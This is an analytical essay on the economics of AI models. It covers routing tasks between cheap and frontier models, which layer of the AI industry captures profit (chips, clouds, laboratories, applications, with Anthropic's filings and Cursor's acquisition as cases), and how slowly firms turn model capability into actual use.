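For the insurer, the last objection is decisive. Its 40,000 claims a year come to fewer than five an hour. If it rents a chip all year to run its own small model, at an assumed $3 an hour, it pays $26,280, or 66 cents a claim, however little computation each claim needs. A frontier model at 50 cents a claim would be cheaper. The insurer could avoid paying for idle time by processing claims in batches overnight. It could also use a provider that runs many customers' tuned models on the same chips, but it would then depend on a central supplier again.

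### Sending each task to the right model

Routing lets a firm use both kinds of model. Suppose it sets up a cascade, like the one in GitHub's Copilot Fusion, using two models with the May prices and the assumed success rates of 94% and 97%. The checker between them catches half of the small model's failures but also sends on some good answers, so that a fifth of all tasks go to the large model. The average running cost is about 6 cents. The remaining failures are the 3% that the checker missed and 3% of the fifth that went to the large model, or 3.6% in all. The best choice then depends on the loss:

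| Loss from a failure | Small model only | Routing | Large model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.07 | $0.10 | $0.28 |
| $10 | $0.61 | $0.42 | $0.55 |
| $100 | $6.01 | $3.66 | $3.25 |

*Expected cost per task, including failures*

Routing is cheapest when a failure costs between about $2 and $31. Below that range, the checks cost more than the failures they prevent, and above it, the failures the checker misses are too expensive. The example slightly overstates routing's advantage, because the tasks that reach the large model are harder than average and the model would probably fail on more than 3% of them. A better checker would widen the range, which is why firms need tests built from their own cases.

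In published tests, the saving depends on the task. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) used people's preferences between pairs of answers to train routers that choose between GPT-4 and a cheaper open model. While keeping 95% of GPT-4's performance, the routers cut costs by more than 85% on a test of open-ended conversation, but by only 45% on general knowledge and 35% on school mathematics.

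Fireworks AI tried a different arrangement on 100 of Harvey's legal tasks, in which the cheaper model decides when it needs help. The open-weight GLM 5.1 did the work and could consult Claude Opus 4.7, then a frontier model. It asked for advice 0.83 times per task on average, mostly when checking a draft. The results were:

| System | Tasks passed out of 100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 |
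| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 |
| Tuned Kimi K2.6 | 15 | $84 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 |

Fireworks AI has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the service that runs the open models. Differences of a few tasks in 100 could also be due to chance, but the differences in cost are too large for that. Compared with GLM 5.1 alone, adding the adviser cost $2.47 more per task and produced six more passes per 100 tasks, so it saves money if each failure costs more than $41. A lawyer's hour costs several times that, so the adviser is probably worth having. The arrangement still needs a frontier model, but uses it less.

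### What people actually use

Cheap models don't yet account for most use, even if they are good enough for most work. Open models' share of the traffic through Vercel's gateway is 29%, one of the few published figures. Лазовский writes in *«Вы платите дважды»* that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, also reports growing interest in open models. In the same piece, Idit Levine, who runs the business-software company Solo.io, says that more large companies are starting to run open models on their own machines after experimenting with commercial services, and that these models offer about 90% of what the leading ones can do.

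*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers about 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter. Open-weight models had reached about a third of the total by late 2025. Among them, models with fewer than 15 billion weights were losing share to larger ones, though Belcak and colleagues had predicted the reverse. More than half of the use of open models was role-play, so the data provide little evidence about insurers or law firms.

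Both companies mainly serve developers who want to switch easily between models. Their figures exclude people who use an AI lab's own apps and firms that run small models on their own machines, so the true share of cheap models could be higher or lower.

A share of traffic is also very different from a share of spending. If 29% of tokens went to models at MiniMax's May price and 71% to models at Claude's, the cheap models would account for less than 2% of spending. The customers who pay the rest may be overspending, as Nadella thinks many do, or they may have tasks on which a failure costs more than $7.95.

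## Which layer earns the money

A laboratory can collect most of what customers spend on models and still keep very little of it, because it has to pay for chips, data centres and the training of its next model, and it can't charge much more than rivals with similar models. Each model's share of spending therefore helps show what customers want, but it is a poor measure of which companies make the profit.

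### Complementary assets

The economist David Teece published the standard account of this problem in 1986. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, uses the CT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body, as its leading case. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at EMI, did the research behind the scanner in the late 1960s. EMI, a British company better known for selling records, brought it to the United States in 1973. The company lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight, and companies that started later took over the market.

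Part of Teece's explanation is how easily others can copy an invention. Coca-Cola has kept its recipe secret for more than a century, but anyone can use the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for solving planning problems. Teece thinks most inventions are hard to protect because rivals can often design around a patent.

His explanation also depends on complementary assets, the other things a company needs in order to sell an invention, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. Some are generic, like a factory that can make any running shoe, and others are specialised. When Mazda introduced a rotary engine, it needed repair shops equipped for that engine, and those shops needed Mazda's cars. If an invention is easy to copy and the specialised assets are scarce, the owners of those assets can take most of the profit. General Electric already sold and serviced X-ray machines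 in hospitals, so it was well placed to take EMI's customers once it had its own scanner.

Suppose three laboratories offer the car insurer equally good claims models, but only one data company has the body-shop prices that the models need. The laboratories will undercut each other until they earn little more than their costs, and the data company can charge the insurer most of what it saves by using the models. If there is only one good model and the prices are on a public website, the laboratory that makes the model can charge the insurer most of the saving.

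Teece adds that complementary assets matter less while companies are still competing over a product's basic design. They become important when one design wins and competition shifts to price. AI agents are still changing quickly, so who profits today may be a poor guide to who will profit in ten years.

### Easy switching and scarce chips

Garicano and Saa-Requejo apply similar economics to the laboratories. They argue first that competition between model providers will stay intense, because providers can't easily lock customers in. A firm gains nothing from using the same model as other firms, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. They say switching models takes only a configuration change. They also expect open-weight models to limit what the laboratories can charge, so that users keep most of the value.

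The second thesis is that chip suppliers have the power that the laboratories lack. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most advanced chips. AI chips accounted for 9% of the output of its N3 production process in 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected that this share would rise to 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have multi-year contracts for N3 capacity, and a newcomer could not quickly get similar ones.

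TSMC and Nvidia ration their products instead of raising prices until demand falls. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies are giving up some income now so that the market will grow. If so, the companies' current profits understate their market power.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo also use EMI as an example, but they give a different reason for its failure. They say EMI spent everything it earned from the scanner on staying ahead, and needed rescuing by 1980. They think AI laboratories face the same problem, because a laboratory that stops to collect its profits lets the others catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $14 billion in three years.

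If EMI failed because it lacked a sales and service network, an AI lab can protect itself by acquiring products, customers and data centres. But if the cost of the race ruined EMI, those acquisitions would help a lab only if they brought in enough money to keep racing.

### Sofi's objection to Nadella

Nadella advises firms to build systems that let them replace any model. Javaid Sofi, writing in the University of Chicago publication ProMarket, thinks this is good advice but notes that it would move money towards Microsoft. Economists call the strategy commoditising a complement. When customers need two products together, the seller of one gains if the other becomes cheap.

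Suppose the insurer would pay up to $40 a claim for an AI system that needs a model and computing time. With one laboratory and one cloud company, each might get $20. If ten laboratories offer equally good models and the price of using a model falls to $2, the cloud company can charge $38. If ten cloud companies also compete, the insurer would keep most of the $40.

Microsoft licensed its operating system, MS-DOS, to any maker of personal computers. The makers competed until their machines were cheap and interchangeable, and Microsoft kept much of the profit. Sofi argues that AI models could now become cheap and interchangeable too, while Microsoft profits from its cloud business, Azure, as it did from MS-DOS. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the 2025 financial year, while one estimate puts revenue from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, at only $2 billion to $4 billion a year. Amazon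 has about 28% of the cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%.

Changing clouds can also be harder than changing models. A firm that builds its tests, data stores and agents with Azure's tools may have to rebuild them to leave. After a two-year investigation, Britain's competition regulator concluded that technical barriers, charges for moving data out, and software licences keep customers with their cloud provider. Sofi recommends that firms limit their use of tools available in only one cloud and, where practical, use a second provider. From January 2027, EU law will stop cloud companies from charging customers to move their data out.

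Sofi acknowledges that Microsoft's interests are more mixed than the comparison with MS-DOS suggests. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. If cheap models halved OpenAI's value, Microsoft would lose more than $67 billion on paper. It gains from cheap models only if extra cloud business more than makes up for that loss.

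### What the accounts show

Public accounts now cover much of the AI business, though not the same periods:

| Layer | Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $216 billion | 60% |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, 2025 | $129 billion | 35% |
| Laboratory | Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −3% |
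| Laboratory | OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −160% |

Most companies in the application layer are private and publish little beyond revenue. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, how much of Harvey's revenue goes to AI labs.

The accounts fit the thesis about chip suppliers well. OpenAI's figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. That payment exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue, and investors covered the shortfall. Microsoft has to buy chips and buildings with the money it receives, so much of it goes to companies like Nvidia.

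Anthropic's accounts, which it had to publish before listing its shares in November, are harder to fit to either thesis. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. The company spent $2.4 billion, about 15% of revenue, on serving customers and $9.7 billion, about 60%, on computing for research and future models. That left about 25% for salaries and everything else.

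The $15 figure counts against the thesis about competition. A company that charges nearly seven times what it costs to serve its customers is not under severe price pressure. Palazzolo makes the same point in the title of *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Much cheaper open-weight models were available throughout this period, so the limit they put on Anthropic's prices must have been high.

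The $60 fits the account of EMI's ruinous race much better. According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If a model earns most of its money within six months, training the next one is closer to a recurring expense than a long-term investment. The figure probably exaggerates how quickly models stop earning, because many customers switch to a new model as soon as it comes out, and some of them would have kept paying for the old one.

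But Anthropic's sales have grown faster than EMI's did, and a company can succeed in an expensive competition if its revenue grows faster than its costs. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. In the year to that second quarter, quarterly revenue grew to almost 15 times its earlier level, while computing costs quadrupled.

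In the next quarter, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. This is the kind of supplier power that Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe. A $2.0 billion charge for matching charitable donations also contributed to the loss. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

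Prices also came under noticeable pressure, though this was far from a price war. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Nolan suggests that competitors' cheaper models may have been a reason for the cuts and discounts.

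### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger and longer than its customers' commitments to it. Most customers can cut their use or leave, often with little or no notice, and at the end of June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue for services it had yet to deliver. By early November it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

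So far, customers have stayed and spent more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. But these customers aren't necessarily locked in. More than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million each in the year to September, enough to make regularly testing other suppliers worthwhile.

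In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models were weaker than OpenAI's, and partly to customers' concerns about how long it keeps their data. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. If he is right about quality, a laboratory's growth can suffer within months of falling behind, much as Garicano and Saa-Requejo would expect. But customers who leave for a better frontier model move their money from one laboratory to another, which doesn't help open-weight models or local adaptation.

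Switching also takes more work than changing a configuration. As Sofi notes, models behave differently and use different formats, so a firm may have to test and rebuild parts of its system. If this work costs the insurer $50,000 and a rival model would save it $1 on each of its 40,000 claims a year, the switch pays for itself in 15 months. If better models come out every few months, the insurer may reasonably wait for its own supplier's next one.

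Anthropic is trying to make customers less likely to switch by offering lower prices per token to those who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It is also trying to depend less on its suppliers through Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. Parekh reports that Anthropic has agreed to about $161 billion of five-year leases for systems built on Google's AI chips, supplied through the chip company Broadcom. Those leases weaken Sofi's argument a little, since a large enough laboratory can bypass the cloud providers, though few of its customers could do the same.

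Cloud companies still have several ways to earn money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, which owed them at least $269 billion for it in October, and resell Anthropic's models to their own customers (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Google also makes chips and frontier models, so it can earn money in every layer. But if Anthropic failed to grow, the cloud companies could be left with half-empty data centres.

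### Products or access to models

Laboratories sell both access to their models and finished products built on them. An insurer's software vendor can buy access to build a claims agent, or the insurer's own programmers can use a product such as Claude Code. If a laboratory earned most of its income from its own products, that would support both Krier's view that products matter most and Doria's view that laboratories will make them.

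Anthropic's accounts don't show how much it earns from products and how much from access to its models. About $13.1 billion of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or 80%, came from businesses that pay according to use rather than individuals with subscriptions. That 80% includes both businesses that pay by the token for Claude Code, which is a product, and those that pay by the token for access to a model, such as a claims vendor.

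Claude Code probably accounted for no more than about a quarter of Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue converted to a yearly figure, in February. Claude Code's run rate passed $2.5 billion that month, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The whole company's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Claude Code's share may well have grown since February, because both Morningstar's analyst and Parekh consider it a main cause of the growth that followed.

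OpenAI has relied much more on its own product from the beginning. It has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, so it was an application company before it sold much to others that build applications.

Revenue comparisons between laboratories also need care because some laboratories report gross revenue and others report net. Suppose the insurer pays $100 to use Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Under gross accounting, the laboratory reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while under net accounting it reports $80 of revenue. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic uses gross accounting, which makes its revenue look larger than that of laboratories that report net.

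### How far behind open-weight models are

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument about prices depends on open-weight models staying close to the frontier. In May 2026 they called the gap small. A reader who had co-written a proposal for a publicly funded European AI laboratory replied under their essay that Chinese developers had reported inflated scores and that independent tests showed Chinese open models falling further behind. The reader cited an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards institute. The reader was unsure how much of the growing gap came from China's shortage of computing power.

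If developers inflate their scores, a chart of published results will make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The US government has its own interest in finding Chinese models inferior, but an outside test is still better evidence than a developer's own results.

Newer results from legal work also suggest the gap between closed and open-weight models has grown. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the open-weight GLM 5.1 by two points on Harvey's tasks. By late November, Gemini 4 Argon led the open-weight Kimi K3 by about 14 points on the updated test.

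This comparison covers only one kind of work, and the two tests used different tasks and software. Claude Opus 4.7 may not have been the best model for legal work at the time of the earlier test. Missing a single criterion fails a task, so a modest difference in quality can double the pass rate. On the document reviews Harvey tested, a tuned open-weight model beat the strongest general models, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the job.

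The price a laboratory can charge for a frontier model depends on how much more the model saves the customer than an open model would, rather than on how many months the open model lags behind. Suppose an open model saves an insurer $100 a claim and costs $1 to run, while a frontier model saves $110. The laboratory can then charge up to $11 a claim before the insurer does better with the open model. If the frontier model saves $150, the laboratory can charge up to $51. The open model could be six months behind in both cases. Faster progress can widen the difference in savings, so the same six-month lag can be worth far more to the laboratory.

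The opposite happens when a task stops getting harder. If both models save $110, the laboratory can't charge more than $1, even if its model is far better at mathematics. Nadella expects this to happen with many ordinary business tasks. An average margin of 85% suggests that it hasn't yet happened with most of what Anthropic's customers buy, although much of that is programming, where a better model still makes an obvious difference.

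The makers of open-weight models also need to earn money, as Kimi K3's licence terms for larger companies show. Open models limit what the laboratories can charge, and if the best ones come with fees, that limit will rise by roughly the amount of the fee.

### The laboratories enter the application layer

In Teece's terms, the laboratories are acquiring complementary assets before others can use them to take the profit. They began with programming, where Claude Code and Codex compete with companies that buy the laboratories' models. Anthropic then moved into office work with Claude Cowork and plug-ins that give Claude instructions and tools for particular industries. OpenAI's Astra for Law does something similar for lawyers.

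Anthropic intends to go much further, and in the papers for its share listing it described a future in which millions of autonomous collaborators work on assignments lasting weeks (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). An agent that could do such work would replace much of what application companies sell.

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a services company whose engineers go into customers' businesses and adapt the lab's models to their work. Both sides of the debate cite this as evidence for their view.

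The organisations with the best models decided that they needed people on site, even though they had every reason to let the models do the job, and this is an argument for local adaptation. At the insurer, those people would find the old claims files, connect the agent to the payment system and persuade the head of claims to change the approval rules. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect these tasks to hold firms back more than any lack of intelligence in the model.

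Someone who expects general models to take over can reply that the laboratories are now adapting the models themselves. Their engineers will see where the agent fails at one insurer after another. Even if contracts keep each insurer's data private, the engineers can build better tools, and the laboratories can train their next models on simulations of the same failures. On this view, each project makes the next one easier, and the engineers are needed only temporarily.

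These interpretations differ on how much work the twentieth insurer will need. If the first insurer takes 50 engineer-weeks and the twentieth takes 45, most of the work is local and the services company will look like an ordinary consultancy. If the twentieth takes five, most of the work is general and the laboratory has turned it into a product. Neither laboratory has published figures like these.

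Services are also less profitable than models. If an engineer costs $6,000 a week and the insurer pays $8,000, the laboratory keeps 25%, compared with the 85% that Anthropic keeps after the cost of serving its models. A laboratory might accept that margin, or even a loss, if each project brought years of token sales. The profit would then appear in the accounts as model revenue, although the local work made the sales possible.

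### Cursor

Cursor, a code editor made by the start-up Anysphere, is a successful application whose suppliers became its rivals. The editor used a model at first to complete a programmer's next few lines and later to carry out whole tasks. Its early success depended on other companies' models. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude.

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI soon followed with Codex. Cursor now had to buy models from two competitors with a large cost advantage. If a programmer pays Cursor $20 a month and uses $25 worth of tokens at the laboratory's list price, Cursor loses $5. At Anthropic's average ratio of serving costs to revenue in the first half of 2026, the same tokens would cost the laboratory less than $4, so it could offer the same subscription and keep more than $16.

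In mid-2025 Cursor replaced a fixed number of requests with an allowance based on what the models cost. Some customers received unexpected bills, and the company apologised and offered refunds. Its business kept growing, and in November 2025 it announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion and a valuation of $29.3 billion, so its dependence on rivals had not stopped customers from choosing it.

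Meanwhile, Cursor had begun making its own models, releasing the first version of Composer, a fast model for programming agents, in October 2025. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and trained it further for its own product. Harvey later did much the same in law with Kimi K3. Starting from an open-weight model gave Cursor a way to depend less on the laboratories without paying for a frontier training run.

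Cursor still wanted more computing power than it had. In April 2026 it announced a partnership to speed up its training with SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX that makes the Grok models. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, days after SpaceX listed on the stock market. The purchase was complete by 14 August. Cursor (2026) announced that it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, and described Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early example of what the two companies could build together.

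Cursor's $60 billion price is good evidence that an application company can own something valuable. Kanchwala, in *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Cursor In $60 Billion All-Stock Deal*, points to Cursor's data from developers and its growing number of users. SpaceX already had chips and a frontier laboratory, but its rivals had more popular coding products, so in Teece's terms SpaceX bought the complementary assets it lacked. However, it paid in newly listed shares, so the price partly reflects how highly investors valued SpaceX that week. The price was also only about 6% of the $965 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic a few weeks earlier.

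Cursor's story also supports Doria's prediction that application companies would have to train models or lose their business to companies that did. Cursor chose to train, and the cost helped lead to its acquisition by an AI laboratory. The new owner also sells computing power to Anthropic, so Anthropic now pays one of its competitors in coding, much as Cursor used to.

Programming may have been an unusually hard business for an independent company to defend against the laboratories. Tests can check a program within minutes, a great deal of code is public, and the laboratories' own programmers know what a good coding tool should do. The laboratories have none of these advantages when competing with a company that settles insurance claims. Such a company also has a much smaller market, which may protect it for a while, since a laboratory that needs $895 billion will go after the largest markets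 first.

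## How quickly capability turns into use

Nobody will earn much from claims agents until insurers use them, whichever company sells them. Suppose that a year after buying an agent, the car insurer still trusts it with only 2,000 of its 40,000 claims. The people around the agent may need more time to adjust, or the agent may be too weak for the job in ways the tests missed. An outsider couldn't tell which from the low number alone, and people who follow AI disagree about which explanation fits most firms today.

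### Four stages

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect it to take decades to transform the economy. Researchers first invent methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn the methods into products, and people start to use them. Finally, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. A breakthrough at the first stage does little to speed up the last. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says he thinks this last stage has hardly begun.

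Some of these stages take longer when mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical formulas that are decades old. The hospital-software company Epic tried a more complex model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected sepsis.

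Learning from experience also takes longer outside the laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because the cars had to be reasonably safe before each round of practice on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many firms to need their own loop of practice and correction, since so much of a firm's knowledge is unwritten. They accept Sutton's Bitter Lesson as a point about methods but think it has never been close to true for products. Social media companies use very general learning methods to recommend posts, but still need about a million lines of ordinary code around them.

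In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly. After the rapid progress of 2026, they still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the speed at which models improve.

### Patel's new employee

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls this sort of explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that a firm should find it much easier to take on a capable AI than a person. The AI could read all the firm's messages and documents in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. An employer can't be sure how good a new recruit will be, but it can make another copy of an AI that has already done well. Firms hire people all the time even though people lack these advantages. Patel also cites the writer Steven Byrnes's point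 that skilled immigrants go straight to work in an economy that is new to them.

If AI could do what such people do, Patel thinks, firms would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on it. He concludes that the models lack something important, mainly the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there replied that a model could easily learn to do that with training. Patel's point is that a human doesn't need a new training programme every time a laboratory prepares its slides differently.

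His comparison is harsh on the firm, though, because a new adjuster joins an insurer that has spent decades organizing itself around people. It already has a payroll, a manager for her, and rules on how much she may approve. For an agent, the insurer still has to decide what it may approve, who answers for its mistakes, and whether customers' data may leave its systems. But it has to settle most of these questions only once, so they explain a slow start with the first agent much better than a slow start with the hundredth.

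### Two fast curves

When Patel put his argument to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei in February 2026, Amodei described two exponential curves, one for the capability of the models and another that follows it for their use. He expects their use to spread much faster than that of any earlier technology, but not instantly.

Amodei's example was Claude Code. A programmer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt it many months before a company such as a large food seller. The large company's lawyers have to review it, and its security and compliance staff have to approve it. Its leaders have to be convinced that it is worth perhaps $50 million, and then explain to the managers below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. Older software may also need rewriting, which he said the model can do, but someone has to instruct it to.

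Delays in adoption can make a capable model look weak. Suppose the potential use of AI grows tenfold a year, and reviews and approvals hold every firm back by eight months. Actual use also grows tenfold a year, but potential use is always 10^(8/12), or about 4.6, times as high. Someone who measured use on a single day would find it 78% below its potential and might well conclude that the models couldn't do the work.

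Amodei's evidence is the revenue of his company, Anthropic, which he says grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. He expected this tenfold annual growth to slow in 2026, but revenue is so far ahead of that pace. Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion from July to September comes to $68 billion a year, whereas tenfold growth would have produced about $40 billion a year by the middle of that quarter. Growth had slowed by then, though, to 47% a quarter, or 4.7-fold over a year.

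Revenue growth shows that customers will pay quickly for something they want, but not how much they gain from it. It is also a poor way to separate Amodei's two curves, because sales rise both when models improve and when more firms complete their approvals. Much of the revenue comes from programming, where adoption has been unusually quick.

Amodei plans for a delay between capability and revenue. He guessed that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" were one to two years away, but that trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two, or conceivably five. A company that ordered a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year too early would go bankrupt, so he ordered less.

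Amodei and Patel disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei said that today's models are not AGI, and Patel accepted that adoption would slow things down slightly. They disagree about how much more firms could do with the models they already have.

### Electric factories and the J-curve

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example from Paul David's work on electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the productivity gains took about 40 years to appear. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half by 1919.

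The gains came once owners redesigned their factories around a separate motor for each machine. That let them stop one machine without stopping the rest, and it gave workers more autonomy. Factories also had to hire and train people differently.

The owners had sensible reasons to wait. A mill with a sound building and working shafts was worth keeping, so electrification went faster in young industries that were building new plants anyway. Electricity was also getting cheaper. Part of the 40-year delay was therefore a wait for better and cheaper technology, and both explanations apply even to this favourite example of slow diffusion.

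The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the dip that Spence expects before such gains the "productivity J-curve". Part of the dip occurs because national statistics count the cost of reorganising a firm but mostly leave out what that work produces.

Suppose the insurer has 100 claims staff who settle 40,000 claims a year, or 400 each. For a year, ten of them clean up old files and write new procedures while the other 90 settle 36,000 claims. Measured output per person falls by 10% to 360, which understates productivity because it leaves out the valuable work the ten have done. The next year all 100 return to claims and settle 48,000. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 360 to 480, which overstates the improvement because 480 is only 20% above the original 400.

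The J-curve can be used to defend any disappointing technology, because a useless technology would produce the same early dip as a useful one. Only the later rise would distinguish them.

### Hospital records

American hospitals went through a long dip despite generous funding. In 2005 researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that electronic medical records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year. In 2008 fewer than one hospital in ten had even a basic system. Under the HITECH Act, the government then paid hospitals and doctors to install these systems, and by 2015 more than 80% of hospitals had one.

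The savings didn't follow, and in 2013 two RAND researchers blamed slow adoption, systems that couldn't exchange data, and a failure to reorganise care around the new records. Even in 2015, only about a quarter of hospitals could find a patient's records elsewhere, send and receive records, and bring them into their own system.

The hospital case supports Narayanan and Kapoor better than the factory case does, because hospitals had bought the technology and still waited years for much of the benefit. But many hospitals bought it to collect a subsidy, and a firm that pays for its own AI has more reason to check that it helps.

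Doctors seem to be taking up the easy uses of AI first. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, according to a 2025 guide in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

### Counting the firms that use AI

The best official figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every 12 weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces how the question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". In October 2026, because of an executive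 order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and explained in brackets that this was the new name for AI.

| Wording of the question | Date | Businesses that had used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| Producing goods or services | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| Any business function | Early November 2025 | 17.3% |
| Any business function | Late September 2026 | 24.6% |
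| Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | Late October 2026 | 25.0% |

The first two figures come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the others from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultant's page that reproduces the Bureau's data. Most of the jump in late 2025 came from the new wording. Under the same wording, use rose by 7.3 points in less than a year, and more than two thirds of that rise came after early May.

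That is much slower than Anthropic's growth, partly because the two figures measure different things. The Bureau counts a plumber who asks a chatbot to word an invoice as one business using AI, and it counts an insurer whose AI agents settle every claim the same way. If the insurer goes from settling ten claims with AI to settling 40,000, Anthropic's revenue may rise a great deal, but the Bureau's figure doesn't change.

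In Willison's averages for the latest surveys under the old name, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees report using AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. The figure for large firms is surprisingly low. If one worker in 12 used AI and these users were spread randomly across firms, 23% of three-person firms would have at least one user, and so would nearly every firm with 250 people. Either AI users are concentrated in a few firms, or whoever fills in the form at a large firm counts only official projects and doesn't know what colleagues do on their own.

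Surveys of executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Over two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for only an hour and a half a week on average.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that about 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of that year, compared with 64% in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft based these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. People in both countries could use much the same models, so capability can't explain most of the gap. The measure counts someone who used AI once the same as someone who used it all day.

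### How deeply people use it

Hours of use show how deeply people have adopted AI better than the number of users does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor choose comparisons that make adoption look slow. Personal computers reached only 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market product, while AI reached 40% within two years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that people may have used them for more hours.

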